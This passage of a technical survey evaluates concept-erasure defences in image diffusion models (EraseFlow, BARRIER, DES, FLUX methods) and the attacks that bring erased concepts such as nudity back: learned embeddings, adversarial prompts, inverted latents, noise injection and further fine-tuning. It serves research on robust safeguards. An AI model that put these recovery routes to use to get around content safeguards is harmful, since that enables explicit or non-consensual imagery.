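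The evidence on learned embeddings is much weaker. Ahn and Jung report that Concept Inversion recovered nudity 5.76% of the time with DES and 6.15% with AdvUnlearn. In the same test, the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached only 35.13%, far below the original model's 94.73% in *BARRIER*, so the low rates with DES and AdvUnlearn don't show much about either defence. TEA's developers did not test their method with Concept Inversion.

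Both methods also share AdvUnlearn's weaknesses because they change only the text encoder. Text embeddings inserted after the encoder should bypass them, and anyone with the weights can put the original encoder back.

DES also distorts some harmless prompts. For the caption "A shirtless man in a hat making lunch", the CLIP score fell from 30.34 to 22.06. The average score fell by 0.84 for the quarter of everyday captions most similar to "nudity" and by 0.99 for the least similar quarter, so the problem was not limited to captions near the erased concept.

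The results for other concepts are harder to interpret. On plain prompts for violence, the success rate was 4.23% against DES and 9.26% against AdvUnlearn. Ahn and Jung trained this version of DES on a further 8,931 pairs covering violence and illegal acts. The AdvUnlearn model has the same FID and CLIP score as the one in the nudity test, so it was probably trained only to erase nudity.

For Van Gogh's style, Ahn and Jung measured a 2% attack success rate against DES under UnlearnDiffAtk, the same as against AdvUnlearn. TEA's developers used LPIPS to measure how much erasure changed pictures in his style. DES scored only 0.16, while AdvUnlearn and TEA both scored 0.40. This small change suggests that much of the style remained after DES, although LPIPS doesn't measure style directly and DES may have worked less well when TEA's developers ran it.

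### Training on whole generation paths

*EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) changes the denoising network instead of the encoder. It treats image generation as a path from random noise to a finished latent. Its loss sums over the steps of a whole path, while ESD trains on single steps drawn at random.

To erase nudity, the program generates a picture from the safe prompt "fully dressed" and records the latent at each step. It then calculates how likely the network would be to produce the same sequence of latents from the prompt "nudity", and adjusts the weights to make that sequence more likely. The prompt "nudity" should eventually produce the pictures that "fully dressed" produced before.

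The loss comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce outcomes with probabilities proportional to a reward:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\log F+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)-\log\beta-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\right)^2$$

The latents $z_T,\dots,z_0$ are those of the safe path, and $c$ is the name of the unwanted concept. The first sum gives the probability that the network follows this path when it is given the name. The second gives the probability of following the path backwards by adding noise, and training does not change this probability. $F$ is a single learned number, and $\beta$ is the reward.

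GFlowNets usually need a way to score each outcome. An earlier version of EraseFlow used a model that judged whether a picture fitted the safe prompt better than the unwanted one, but Kusumba and colleagues replaced it with the same reward for every safe path. The scoring model seems unnecessary, since this change lowered the success rate from 2.53% to 0.00% on Ring-A-Bell's prompts and from 1.7% to 0.60% on MMA-Diffusion's, though the rate rose from 2.1% to 2.8% on I2P.

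They also prove that, under certain assumptions, if the loss reaches zero, the edited model treats the concept's name exactly as the original model treated the safe prompt. They conclude that the concept is "completely erased", which goes too far because the proof covers only the name, and Concept Inversion doesn't need the name.

The theory also doesn't explain why the size of the reward matters. The learned number $F$ could offset any constant $\beta$, so the choice of $\beta$ should make no difference in the end. In practice, nudity erasure was poor when $\log\beta$ was 1 or less and worked best between 2 and 3. Training lasts only 20 iterations, so $F$ may not have time to adjust.

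Kusumba and colleagues compared EraseFlow with earlier methods on nudity, using Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.49% | 55.20% | 100% | 18.92 | 26.38 | – |
| ESD | 13.92% | 11.00% | 78.81% | 18.84 | 25.86 | 45 min |
| RACE | 0.00% | 2.80% | 50.84% | 21.43 | 25.22 | 225 min |
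| AdvUnlearn | 1.20% | 0.00% | 16.94% | 21.64 | 24.83 | 1,440 min |
| EraseFlow | 0.00% | 0.60% | 33.89% | 17.93 | 25.67 | 2.8 min |
| EraseFlow with AdvUnlearn | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.42% | 22.16 | 24.97 | 1,455 min |

EraseFlow beat RACE on robustness and image quality and took about an eightieth of the time, but it needs 42 GB of graphics memory, twice as much as RACE. AdvUnlearn was still clearly more robust than EraseFlow, as UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it half as often. Kusumba and colleagues object that AdvUnlearn's training uses the same kind of attack as the test. The objection has some merit, since both attacks work at the front of the prompt.

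The combination of AdvUnlearn and EraseFlow was far more robust than either method alone. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder and EraseFlow changes the denoising network, so an attack has to get past both changes. But this best result still depends on AdvUnlearn's search and has the highest FID in the table.

Training towards a chosen safe prompt is also useful when only part of an object needs to be erased. Kusumba and colleagues removed the logos from Nike shoes and Coca-Cola bottles and the wings from a Pegasus. They used a question-answering test to score both how well each method removed the detail and how well it preserved the rest of the picture. EraseFlow got the highest total, 76.01, compared with 71.32 for the next best method. ESD removed the details more thoroughly but scored only 59.40 because it removed too much else.

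### Limiting the change to everything else

Any method that edits the denoising network has to limit its changes, because changes that are too large degrade other images. *BARRIER* sets this limit with a bound on activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a network.

The program first runs examples of the unwanted concept through the model and finds the few directions in which their activations vary most. Along each direction, erasure may act within the range covered by the middle 90% of the values. The program protects the ranges on either side, out to limits wide enough to also include the activations of harmless examples.

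Suppose the concept's values along one direction run from −1 to 1, and the protected ranges are −3 to −1 and 1 to 4. If training changes a weight by 0.1, the layer's output shifts by between −0.3 and −0.1 in the lower range and by between 0.1 and 0.4 in the upper range. The penalty adds the squares of these four limits: 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.27. Keeping this sum small limits the change everywhere in the protected ranges, including at points no training example reached, whereas training with a retain set like AdvUnlearn's checks only the prompts in that set.

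In this example, however, the same weight change shifts the output by at most 0.1 between −1 and 1, so it has the least effect where the erasure is supposed to happen. BARRIER's developers acknowledge that protecting the surrounding ranges also restricts the erasure, and that a developer has to choose how to balance the two.

The guarantee therefore concerns what the model keeps, and its bound does not limit the chance that an attack will bring the concept back. The erasure comes from a separate loss, adapted from SalUn, that trains the model to respond to the concept's prompt as it would to a different prompt.

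The three attacks on BARRIER produced nudity for 36, 16 and 13 of 95 prompts (37.89%, 16.84% and 13.68%). STEREO's rates were all at or below 4.21%. AdvUnlearn also did better than BARRIER against the two typed attacks, but Concept Inversion succeeded against it 66.31% of the time, well above BARRIER's worst result. The BARRIER paper implicitly concedes the advantage of adversarial training, since it claims that BARRIER is the most resilient of the methods trained without it, and only on two of the three attacks.

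### Is the search still worth it?

*VisualErase*, from October 2026, redirects the denoising network's visual path and leaves the link from text to image unchanged. If that removes the concept from the image-generation process itself, an attacker should gain little by finding new words for it. The paper reports a 0% attack success rate for artists' styles across seven attacks.

VisualErase's attack success rate of zero is for a style, while BARRIER's three rates are for nudity, so the comparison doesn't show that VisualErase is more robust. For nudity, VisualErase's rate under UnlearnDiffAtk was 30.5% by NudeNet's count. A rate of zero is also less remarkable for a style, since S-GRACE and Receler had already blocked every typed attack on Van Gogh's style. Resistance to typed attacks also doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks, as RACE's failure under Concept Inversion showed.

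Part of the case for leaving out the search is shorter training time. TEA trains in about 5 seconds and DES in 90, while *TEA* reports about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn. But AdvUnlearn is unusually slow. S-GRACE takes four minutes, including its search, which is only slightly longer than EraseFlow takes.

The best evidence that these methods are robust is that DES matched AdvUnlearn against typed attacks on nudity, with better image quality. The tests of DES, TEA and EraseFlow did not include STEREO, S-GRACE or AEGIS, which are stronger than AdvUnlearn in several respects. Most of the scores come from the developers of competing methods, who worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. STEREO still has the best result against learned embeddings in a test that the unprotected model clearly failed.

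Developers who leave adversarial search out of training still need it for testing. EraseFlow produced no nudity on Ring-A-Bell's ready-made prompts, but a new search against the finished model succeeded about a third of the time.

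## Tests that do not go through the text

Concept Inversion, UnlearnDiffAtk and the other embedding tests search for a word or vector that brings an erased concept back. If the search fails, the model may have lost the concept, or it may still be able to draw the concept but no longer do so from text. A denoising network that no longer responds to any description of a church might still finish an image of a church that another model had started. This could happen in practice with image editors, which start from a picture as well as a prompt.

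### Steering away and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two things that erasure might do. In "guidance-based avoidance", the network can still generate the concept, but the prompt now steers it elsewhere. In "destruction-based removal", the network has become unlikely to generate the concept whatever the input. This builds on co-author Pham's earlier distinction between lowering a picture's probability for certain inputs and lowering it for all of them.

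Prompting an erased model with the concept's name can't show whether the model has lost the concept or only the link from the name to the concept. A diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a meaningless string of letters, so it could respond to "church" with a landscape with no church in either case.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artists' styles. Five were ESD-x, ESD-u, Unified Concept Editing, RECE and STEREO. The sixth, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The seventh, the task-vector method, subtracts a weight change from the model, which Pham and colleagues had tried on handwritten digits.

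### Finishing a picture that another model started

In one test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, alongside the results for plain prompts and learned embeddings. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts, which the model should have kept:

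| Method | By name | Learned embedding | Taking over after 5 steps | Taking over after 10 steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
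| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

Learned embeddings were the strongest test overall, but they did not distinguish STEREO from task vectors, which resisted them equally well. The two methods differed when the original model started each picture and the erased model took over after ten steps. The concept then came back in 21.2% of STEREO's pictures and 6.1% of those from the task-vector models. When the original model ran all the steps, the classifier recognised the concept 78.0% of the time.

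Lu and colleagues classify gradient ascent as removal and ESD and Unified Concept Editing as avoidance. They acknowledge that STEREO and task vectors don't fit neatly into either category, because their robustness depends on the test. The methods closest to removal also did the most damage to other concepts, which were recognisable in only 52% to 60% of pictures.

In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) later ran the five-step version on their own method, HiRM. HiRM changes only the first layer of the text encoder, training it until the encoder's final output for "Van Gogh", for instance, resembles its output for "painting". The classifier recognised the erased concept in 9.4% of HiRM's pictures and other concepts in 81.1%. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' results from Lu and colleagues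 for comparison. They put the ESD variants at 21% to 37%, although their own table gives 32.5% and 37.8% for this test.

HiRM's low score also exposes a weakness in the test. HiRM doesn't change the denoising network, so the network can still generate every erased concept. The drop from 78.0% to 9.4% must come from the altered text embedding, which steers the image away from the concept after the handover. Finishing a started image therefore still depends partly on the text, so a low score doesn't prove that the concept was removed. A high score is more informative because it means the concept appeared despite the steering.

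Lu and colleagues also tried inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture. They covered a central square, about a fifth of the area, in pictures of the concept. When they ran the classifier on the whole completed picture, it recognised the concept 61.7% to 69.1% of the time for the erased models and 77.7% for the original model. The erasure methods' scores are close because most of the object, such as a church, was already visible before the model filled in the square.

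They therefore used CLIP to measure how closely the filled-in square alone matched the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, Unified Concept Editing 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. This measure doesn't fully support their two categories either, because ESD-u, supposedly a case of avoidance, put slightly less of the concept into the square (23.9) than gradient ascent did (24.8).

### Adding noise

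A third test uses no picture of the concept. A sampler can run without any randomness after the start, in which case the starting latent and the prompt fix the result. Lu and colleagues instead add fresh noise after every denoising step:

$$z_{t-1}=(z_t-\alpha\,\epsilon_D)+\eta\,\epsilon$$

The bracketed term is the ordinary step, which removes some of the predicted noise $\epsilon_D$. The new noise $\epsilon$ is random, and $\eta$ sets its strength. If erasure only diverts the sampler from its usual path to the concept, the added noise may push it back into a region from which the network still generates a church.

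For each prompt, the test generates 24 pictures with different amounts of noise and keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 30.7% of the selected pictures for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for Unified Concept Editing. An existing sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise reached 20.4%, 13.0% and 16.9% respectively. Some of the improvement may come from choosing the best of 24 pictures, so the test measures what a persistent user could get rather than the typical result.

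RECE reached 13.0%, task vectors 11.0%, gradient ascent 2.7% and STEREO 1.1%. In a few examples with a church, the noise succeeded where both a learned embedding and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise gives the concept a nonzero probability of returning. The proof assumes that the erased model still contains weak traces of the concept, so it can't show that such traces exist. The probability could also be far too small to matter.

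Finally, Lu and colleagues compared what the models drew in place of the concept as they strengthened the erasure. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one substitute, while ESD's pictures varied. This fits their theory that when the prompt still guides a model towards a concept it can no longer draw, the model should draw the nearest thing it can. This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because, as they recognise, avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

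### Learned embeddings and inverted latents in M-ErasureBench

A user who can choose the starting latent has another way around the text. Image editors often obtain such a latent by inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from an existing picture. Each step of a common method, DDIM inversion, is

$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta\right)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta$$

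where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 for a clean picture towards 0 for pure noise. The bracket takes out the predicted noise, and the last term puts it back at the next, higher level.

Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0, the network predicts 0.5, and $\bar\alpha$ falls from 0.64 to 0.36. The new value is 0.75 × (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.925. If the network predicts 0.5 again when the step is reversed, the sampler turns 0.925 into exactly 1.0. After all the steps, the user has a latent that looks like noise but that the sampler turns into something close to the original picture.

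*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents as ways of bringing back erased concepts. It tests ESD, Unified Concept Editing and Receler on ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 150 pictures per class, and uses an object detector to count how often the erased class appears.

In their white-box tests, they computed the embedding or latent on the erased model itself. In the black-box tests, they computed it on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and passed it to the erased model. An attacker in the second position doesn't need the erased weights, but does need a service that accepts embeddings or latents. The rates for inverted latents are for an empty prompt:

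| Input | Access | ESD | Unified Concept Editing | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | – | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | – | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | White-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding | Black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Inverted latent | White-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent | Black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

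Receler's adversarial training protected it well against Ring-A-Bell and partly against learned embeddings, but hardly at all against inverted latents. This is unsurprising, since Receler trains only against vectors attached to the text embedding.

Access to the erased model made a large difference for learned embeddings. However, Weng and colleagues recovered much of that difference without access by slightly disturbing the example pictures before learning the embedding on the original model. This raised the rate from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for Unified Concept Editing, but only marginally for Receler. They suggest that the disturbance shifts the embedding's meaning, which would agree with Pham and colleagues' finding that ESD blocks only a small region around the concept's name.

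With inverted latents, an empty prompt was the most effective and naming the erased concept was the least. In the white-box tests, the empty prompt gave rates above 92%, while naming the concept still gave rates above 50%. The name apparently triggers the steering that the model learned during erasure, and an empty prompt does not. This may also explain why Unified Concept Editing did no better in the black-box test than in the white-box one. It edits only the layers that process the prompt, so with an empty prompt the edited model should behave much like the original.

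Weng and colleagues propose a repair called IRECE, which acts during sampling. At one chosen step, it uses cross-attention maps to find the regions of the latent that respond to the concept's name, and replaces them with fresh noise:

$$z_t^*=(1-M)\odot z_t+M\odot\xi$$

The mask $M$ is 1 in those regions and 0 elsewhere, $\xi$ is the noise, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. If the latent came from a photograph of an aeroplane, it should keep the sky but no longer help the model draw the aeroplane. The erased model then completes the image.

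In the white-box test with an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for Unified Concept Editing and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. These reductions of 40.5 to 57.8 percentage points are larger than the "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract. But anyone who has the weights can leave IRECE out, so it would be more useful to a company that runs an image editor on its own servers.

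### When the test supplies the concept

An inverted latent comes from a picture of the concept, and Weng and colleagues write that it "inherently preserves concept-related information". A model that turns such a latent back into an aeroplane may be reproducing the aeroplane it received. The same objection applies to learned embeddings, but it is much stronger for inverted latents, because a token embedding has only 768 numbers, while the latent of a standard picture has 16,384 and records the picture's layout.

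The white-box results for inverted latents are therefore poor evidence that the models retained the concepts. Inversion and sampling use the same network, so their steps largely undo each other, whatever the picture shows. All three methods scored between 92% and 95%, so the scores are little help in judging any one of them. Weng and colleagues could have checked this by inverting pictures of something the model had never seen, but they report no such control. The black-box results are more useful because the three models reproduced the concept at quite different rates from the same latents, which means the latent alone did not determine the outcome.

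Lu and colleagues used better controls in their tests. They scored inpainting only inside the missing square, which excludes the part of the picture they had supplied. In the test with unfinished pictures, models erased with gradient ascent received the same kind of five-step start as the others but produced the concept only 1.1% of the time, so the start is not enough by itself. Producing the concept must also depend on something in the network that gradient ascent destroyed and Unified Concept Editing left in place.

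This control has a weakness. Gradient ascent also damaged the models' ability to draw other things, so they might have failed to finish any picture well. A fairer control would test the models on unfinished pictures of other concepts, or give the same unfinished pictures of churches to an undamaged model that was never trained on any.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the noise test, because random noise contains no picture of a church. Choosing one of 24 pictures adds fewer than five bits of information, far too little to describe a building. ESD-u produces the concept in 27.7% of these trials, so the ability must come from the model. Of the tests in this section, this one gives the clearest evidence that ESD steers away from concepts without removing them.

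A newer attack, IVO, searches for a starting latent instead of just taking one from inversion. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* introduces IVO and reports that it brought concepts back in models from eight erasure methods. The search rewards pictures that still match the prompt, because pictures that merely fool the detector could otherwise inflate the success rate. But the search begins from a picture of the concept, so the objection still applies.

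The objection also matters for safety, because a person who can recover an aeroplane only by supplying a photograph of one has gained very little. The greater danger is an editor that adds forbidden content to a harmless photograph, as in the requests to undress people that AI Forensics collected. M-ErasureBench doesn't measure that danger, because it covers only animals and vehicles and its inverted latents come from pictures that already contain them.

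### Looking for traces inside the network

Other researchers have looked at the network's activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a network usually spreads information about an object over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that makes activations easier to interpret. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and describes each set of activations as a sum of just a few of them:

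$$f=\operatorname{TopK}\left(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_e(h-b)+b_e)\right),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,f+b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one region of the picture and $f$ gives the strength of each feature. The matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_e$ are learned. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest. The matrix $W_d$ contains the features, which the autoencoder adds together to rebuild the activations as $\hat h$. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because at most $K$ features can be active at a time, each tends to specialise, so one might respond to fur and another to wheels.

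Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used these features for a test called SAE-Audit. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model's activations and then used them to read both the original and the erased model. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as there were activations in its input, with at most 32 features active at once.

To find the features for a cat, SAE-Audit runs pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog". If a feature is stronger for the cat prompts by 2.0 in the original model and by 0.5 in the erased one, a quarter of the difference has survived the erasure. SAE-Audit selects features that reliably distinguish the concept in the original model but have lost most of that difference in the erased one. During generation, it adds the original differences for about 30 of these features to the erased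 model's activations, without changing the weights or the prompt.

Shi and colleagues tried this with six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough prompts on which the erasure worked. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it significantly more often with the selected features than with random features of the same strengths, and the difference was at least 20 percentage points. For example, after Unified Concept Editing erased cats, the selected features brought them back in 76% of pictures and random features in none.

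Recovery met this standard in 40 of the 67 combinations: 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for artists' styles and copyrighted characters or logos. The total is generous because it counts a success under either of two ways of choosing the layers, which separately gave 22 and 37. Shi and colleagues call these experiments exploratory because some early results on the test scenes had influenced the design.

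A new test with the settings fixed in advance gave a weaker result. The selected features brought back cats in 7 of 48 pictures and random features in none. This difference of 15 percentage points was below the original standard. Detectors can mistake a fragment for the concept, and some pictures showed cat fur without a cat. Three people judged a separate sample and found both a recognisable cat and the scene in the prompt in 10 of 20 pictures made with the selected features, compared with 1 of 20 made with random features.

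The objection to the tests with pictures also applies to SAE-Audit, because the strengths it adds come from the original model. Shi and colleagues could make a cat-like concept appear even when the prompt didn't mention it. Their controls show that the choice of features matters. With the better way of choosing layers, the selected features succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 4% for features of a different concept and 2% for random features. These results show only that the added features contain information about the concept, not how much the erased model had retained, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

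The result shows that the later layers can still turn those features into a picture. This is expected for five of the six methods, because they change only the cross-attention layers. Recovery met the standard in 35 of their 54 combinations. The sixth method, ESD-u, changes the other layers instead, and recovery met the standard in only 5 of its 13 combinations. This suggests that editing those layers may remove concepts more thoroughly, but one method is too few to show it.

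### Recovery by further training

Anyone who holds the weights can also train an erased model further. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether a small amount of training could reverse ESD and Unified Concept Editing on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used two kinds of training and a classifier that recognised the ten test objects in 74.88% of the original model's pictures:

| Erasure method | After erasure | After the first kind of training | After the second kind |
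|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Both kinds took at most a few minutes on one consumer graphics card. The first kind completely restored the objects ESD had erased, so ESD gives little lasting protection once the weights are public.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts were still in the models and that erasure had only suppressed them. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because further training can also teach a model something new. The second kind of training uses example pictures. CLIP's average similarity score for the five artists' styles was 0.219 in the original model, 0.093 after ESD and 0.666 after this training. A score three times the original can't come only from restoring what the model had before. As with Concept Inversion, distinguishing recovery from new learning would require a comparison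 with a model that had never seen the concept.

Training on unrelated pictures is a better test of what remains of an erased concept, because such pictures can't teach it to the model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* cites a study in which erased concepts reappeared after such training. A user who adapts an erased model for a harmless purpose could therefore undo part of the erasure without meaning to.

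## Whether the results carry over to FLUX and similar models

Most of the evidence so far comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Newer open models, such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 (2024) and Stable Diffusion 3, encode the prompt differently, use a different kind of image network and are trained with a different loss. An attack designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may need to be adapted before it works on these models, so a low attack success rate may mean only that nobody has adapted the attack well.

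### A transformer with two text encoders

The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes in the prompt through separate cross-attention layers, which FLUX.1 doesn't have. FLUX.1's image network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it treats patches of the latent as tokens, much like words. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as 19 "dual-stream" blocks followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks, all of which process text and image together.

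Each token produces a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key decides how much the first draws on the second. Leaving out a scaling factor, the attention weights are

$$W=\operatorname{softmax}(QK^\top),\qquad Q=[Q_{\text{text}},Q_{\text{image}}],\quad K=[K_{\text{text}},K_{\text{image}}]$$

If the prompt mentions a football, the column of $W$ for that word shows which parts of the picture attend to it, so joint attention can serve the same function as cross-attention.

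FLUX.1 also uses two text encoders. CLIP supplies only a coarse summary of the prompt. The detailed text embedding comes from T5, a larger encoder that Google trained on text alone. This embedding contains up to 1,048,576 numbers (256 positions of 4,096 each), about 18 times as many as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Jiang and colleagues found that optimising CLIP's embeddings hardly changed FLUX's pictures. A defence such as AdvUnlearn, which retrains only CLIP, would probably do little for FLUX unless it also retrained T5.

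### Predicting a velocity instead of noise

Stable Diffusion 1.4 learns to predict the noise in a latent. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, which mixes the clean latent $z_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line:

$$z_s=(1-s)\,z_0+s\,\epsilon$$

The noise level $s$ runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity, which is the rate at which the latent changes as $s$ increases. On this line the velocity is $\epsilon-z_0$, so the old and new losses are

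$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert(\epsilon-z_0)-v_\theta(z_s,c,s)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Suppose one number in the clean latent is 1.0 and the noise is −0.5. The velocity is −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5, and at $s=0.4$ the mixture is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4. Moving back along the velocity gives 0.4 − 0.4 × (−1.5) = 1.0, which recovers the original value in one step. In practice the sampler needs more steps, because many pairs of picture and noise pass through the same latent. *BEM* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) explains that the network learns the average of their velocities, so the sampler's path can bend.

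Erasure can adapt to the new loss fairly easily. On the straight line, a noise prediction converts directly into a velocity, $v=(\epsilon-z_s)/(1-s)$, so ESD's target keeps its form with velocities in place of noise predictions. Attacks that minimise the prediction error can make the same substitution. The new text encoder and the joint attention are harder to deal with.

### Older attacks on erased FLUX models

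Jiang and colleagues applied six erasure methods to FLUX.1-dev, one of them at two strengths, and attacked the results. They conclude that attacks built for earlier models perform poorly on FLUX. These are some of their success rates for nudity on 109 I2P prompts. EraseAnything is a method designed for FLUX, and ConceptPrune removes the neurons that respond most to the concept:

| Model | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
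|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified FLUX.1-dev | 44.04% | 40.36% | 100.00% |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.11% | 27.50% | 85.32% |
| ESD ($\eta=1$) | 21.10% | 11.01% | 76.14% |
| EraseAnything | 29.35% | 29.35% | 82.57% |
| ConceptPrune | 10.09% | 11.92% | 64.22% |

The conclusion holds for Ring-A-Bell, which never raised the rate for an erased model by more than four percentage points and sometimes lowered it. UnlearnDiffAtk looks very successful, but Jiang and colleagues say that on FLUX it often produced distorted pictures that the nudity detector flagged anyway. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why UnlearnDiffAtk also did well on artists' styles. For Van Gogh's style, it raised the top-three rate from 12% to 60% with Ablating Concepts and from 2% to 24% with ESD.

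Jiang and colleagues' explanation starts with the text encoder. They estimated Ring-A-Bell's direction for nudity from 50 pairs of sentences. The five closest words in CLIP's vocabulary all described undress, while the five closest in T5's included "matter" and "leader". They reason that T5 represents the meaning of a whole sentence, so the direction is no longer close to useful words.

The rest of the explanation is that the erased models had weaker attention to the concept's words, seen in the columns of $W$, so those words had less influence on the image. An attack that only rewrites the prompt does not directly undo this. Jiang and colleagues claim that all existing erasure methods for FLUX rely on this mechanism, but their attention maps cover only four of the six they tested. They also adapted ESD and Ablating Concepts to edit the query and key weights, which determine attention, so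 this choice may account for part of the pattern. ConceptPrune, which works on neurons outside the attention layers, resisted attack best.

Later tests disagree about how well the older attacks transfer. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, also attacked EraseAnything on FLUX.1-dev, with the same detector and threshold:

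| Test of EraseAnything | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 29.35% | 29.35% | 82.57% |
| Tae and colleagues | 10.18% | 18.60% | 23.86% |
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | 4.7% | 58.9% to 67.4% | 21.8% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in scoring and prompts. Tae and colleagues counted only explicit body parts. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used existing collections of adversarial prompts, and ran their test without an attack on all 4,703 I2P prompts. Even so, their Ring-A-Bell prompts brought back nudity more than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack fails on FLUX. Perhaps a search through T5 finds nothing useful, but words already found with CLIP still work.

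### What a failed attack shows

A low success rate can simply mean that the search was poor, as Chin and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion. On FLUX the search has more ways to fail because the embedding is far larger, a single prompt can take more than 20 minutes, and the attack may be adjusting an input, such as CLIP's summary, that hardly affects the picture.

Tests by Tae and colleagues show that an attack's failure can be misleading. They also ran UnlearnDiffAtk on an ESD version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got a success rate of 3.51%, while the attack's developers had reported 76.05%. Stricter scoring can explain part of the difference. But across six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack averaged about 6%, less than the 8.60% that Tae and colleagues measured without any attack. Since it barely worked on the model it was built for, its weak results on FLUX are little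 evidence of how well FLUX resists attacks.

Both studies recovered concepts by training the erased models a little further. Jiang and colleagues brought back nudity for 72% to 99% of prompts, although the model that reached 99% had already produced as much nudity as unmodified FLUX before the extra training. Tae and colleagues raised the average for six erased FLUX models from 7.60% to 50.47%. So even if an erased model withstands a prompt attack, its protection may not last once the weights are public.

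However, these recoveries don't prove that the concepts had survived erasure. The method of Tae and colleagues learns from the original model, which supplies both the example pictures and the training targets, and anyone who has that model doesn't need to repair the erased one. As in Liu and Zhang's experiment, the retraining also went beyond recovery. The models produced nudity more than twice as often as unmodified FLUX.1-dev, which scored 19.65% on the same strict measure. When unrelated pictures replaced the examples, the rate for the ESD model was 2.81% instead of 38.25%.

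Neither kind of test can therefore settle whether an erased FLUX model has lost a concept or merely steers away from it.

### Erasing concepts in FLUX

EraseAnything (Daiheng Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains small added weights called LoRA adapters. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W_0+BA$. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, adapting a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix means training 24,576 numbers instead of 9.4 million.

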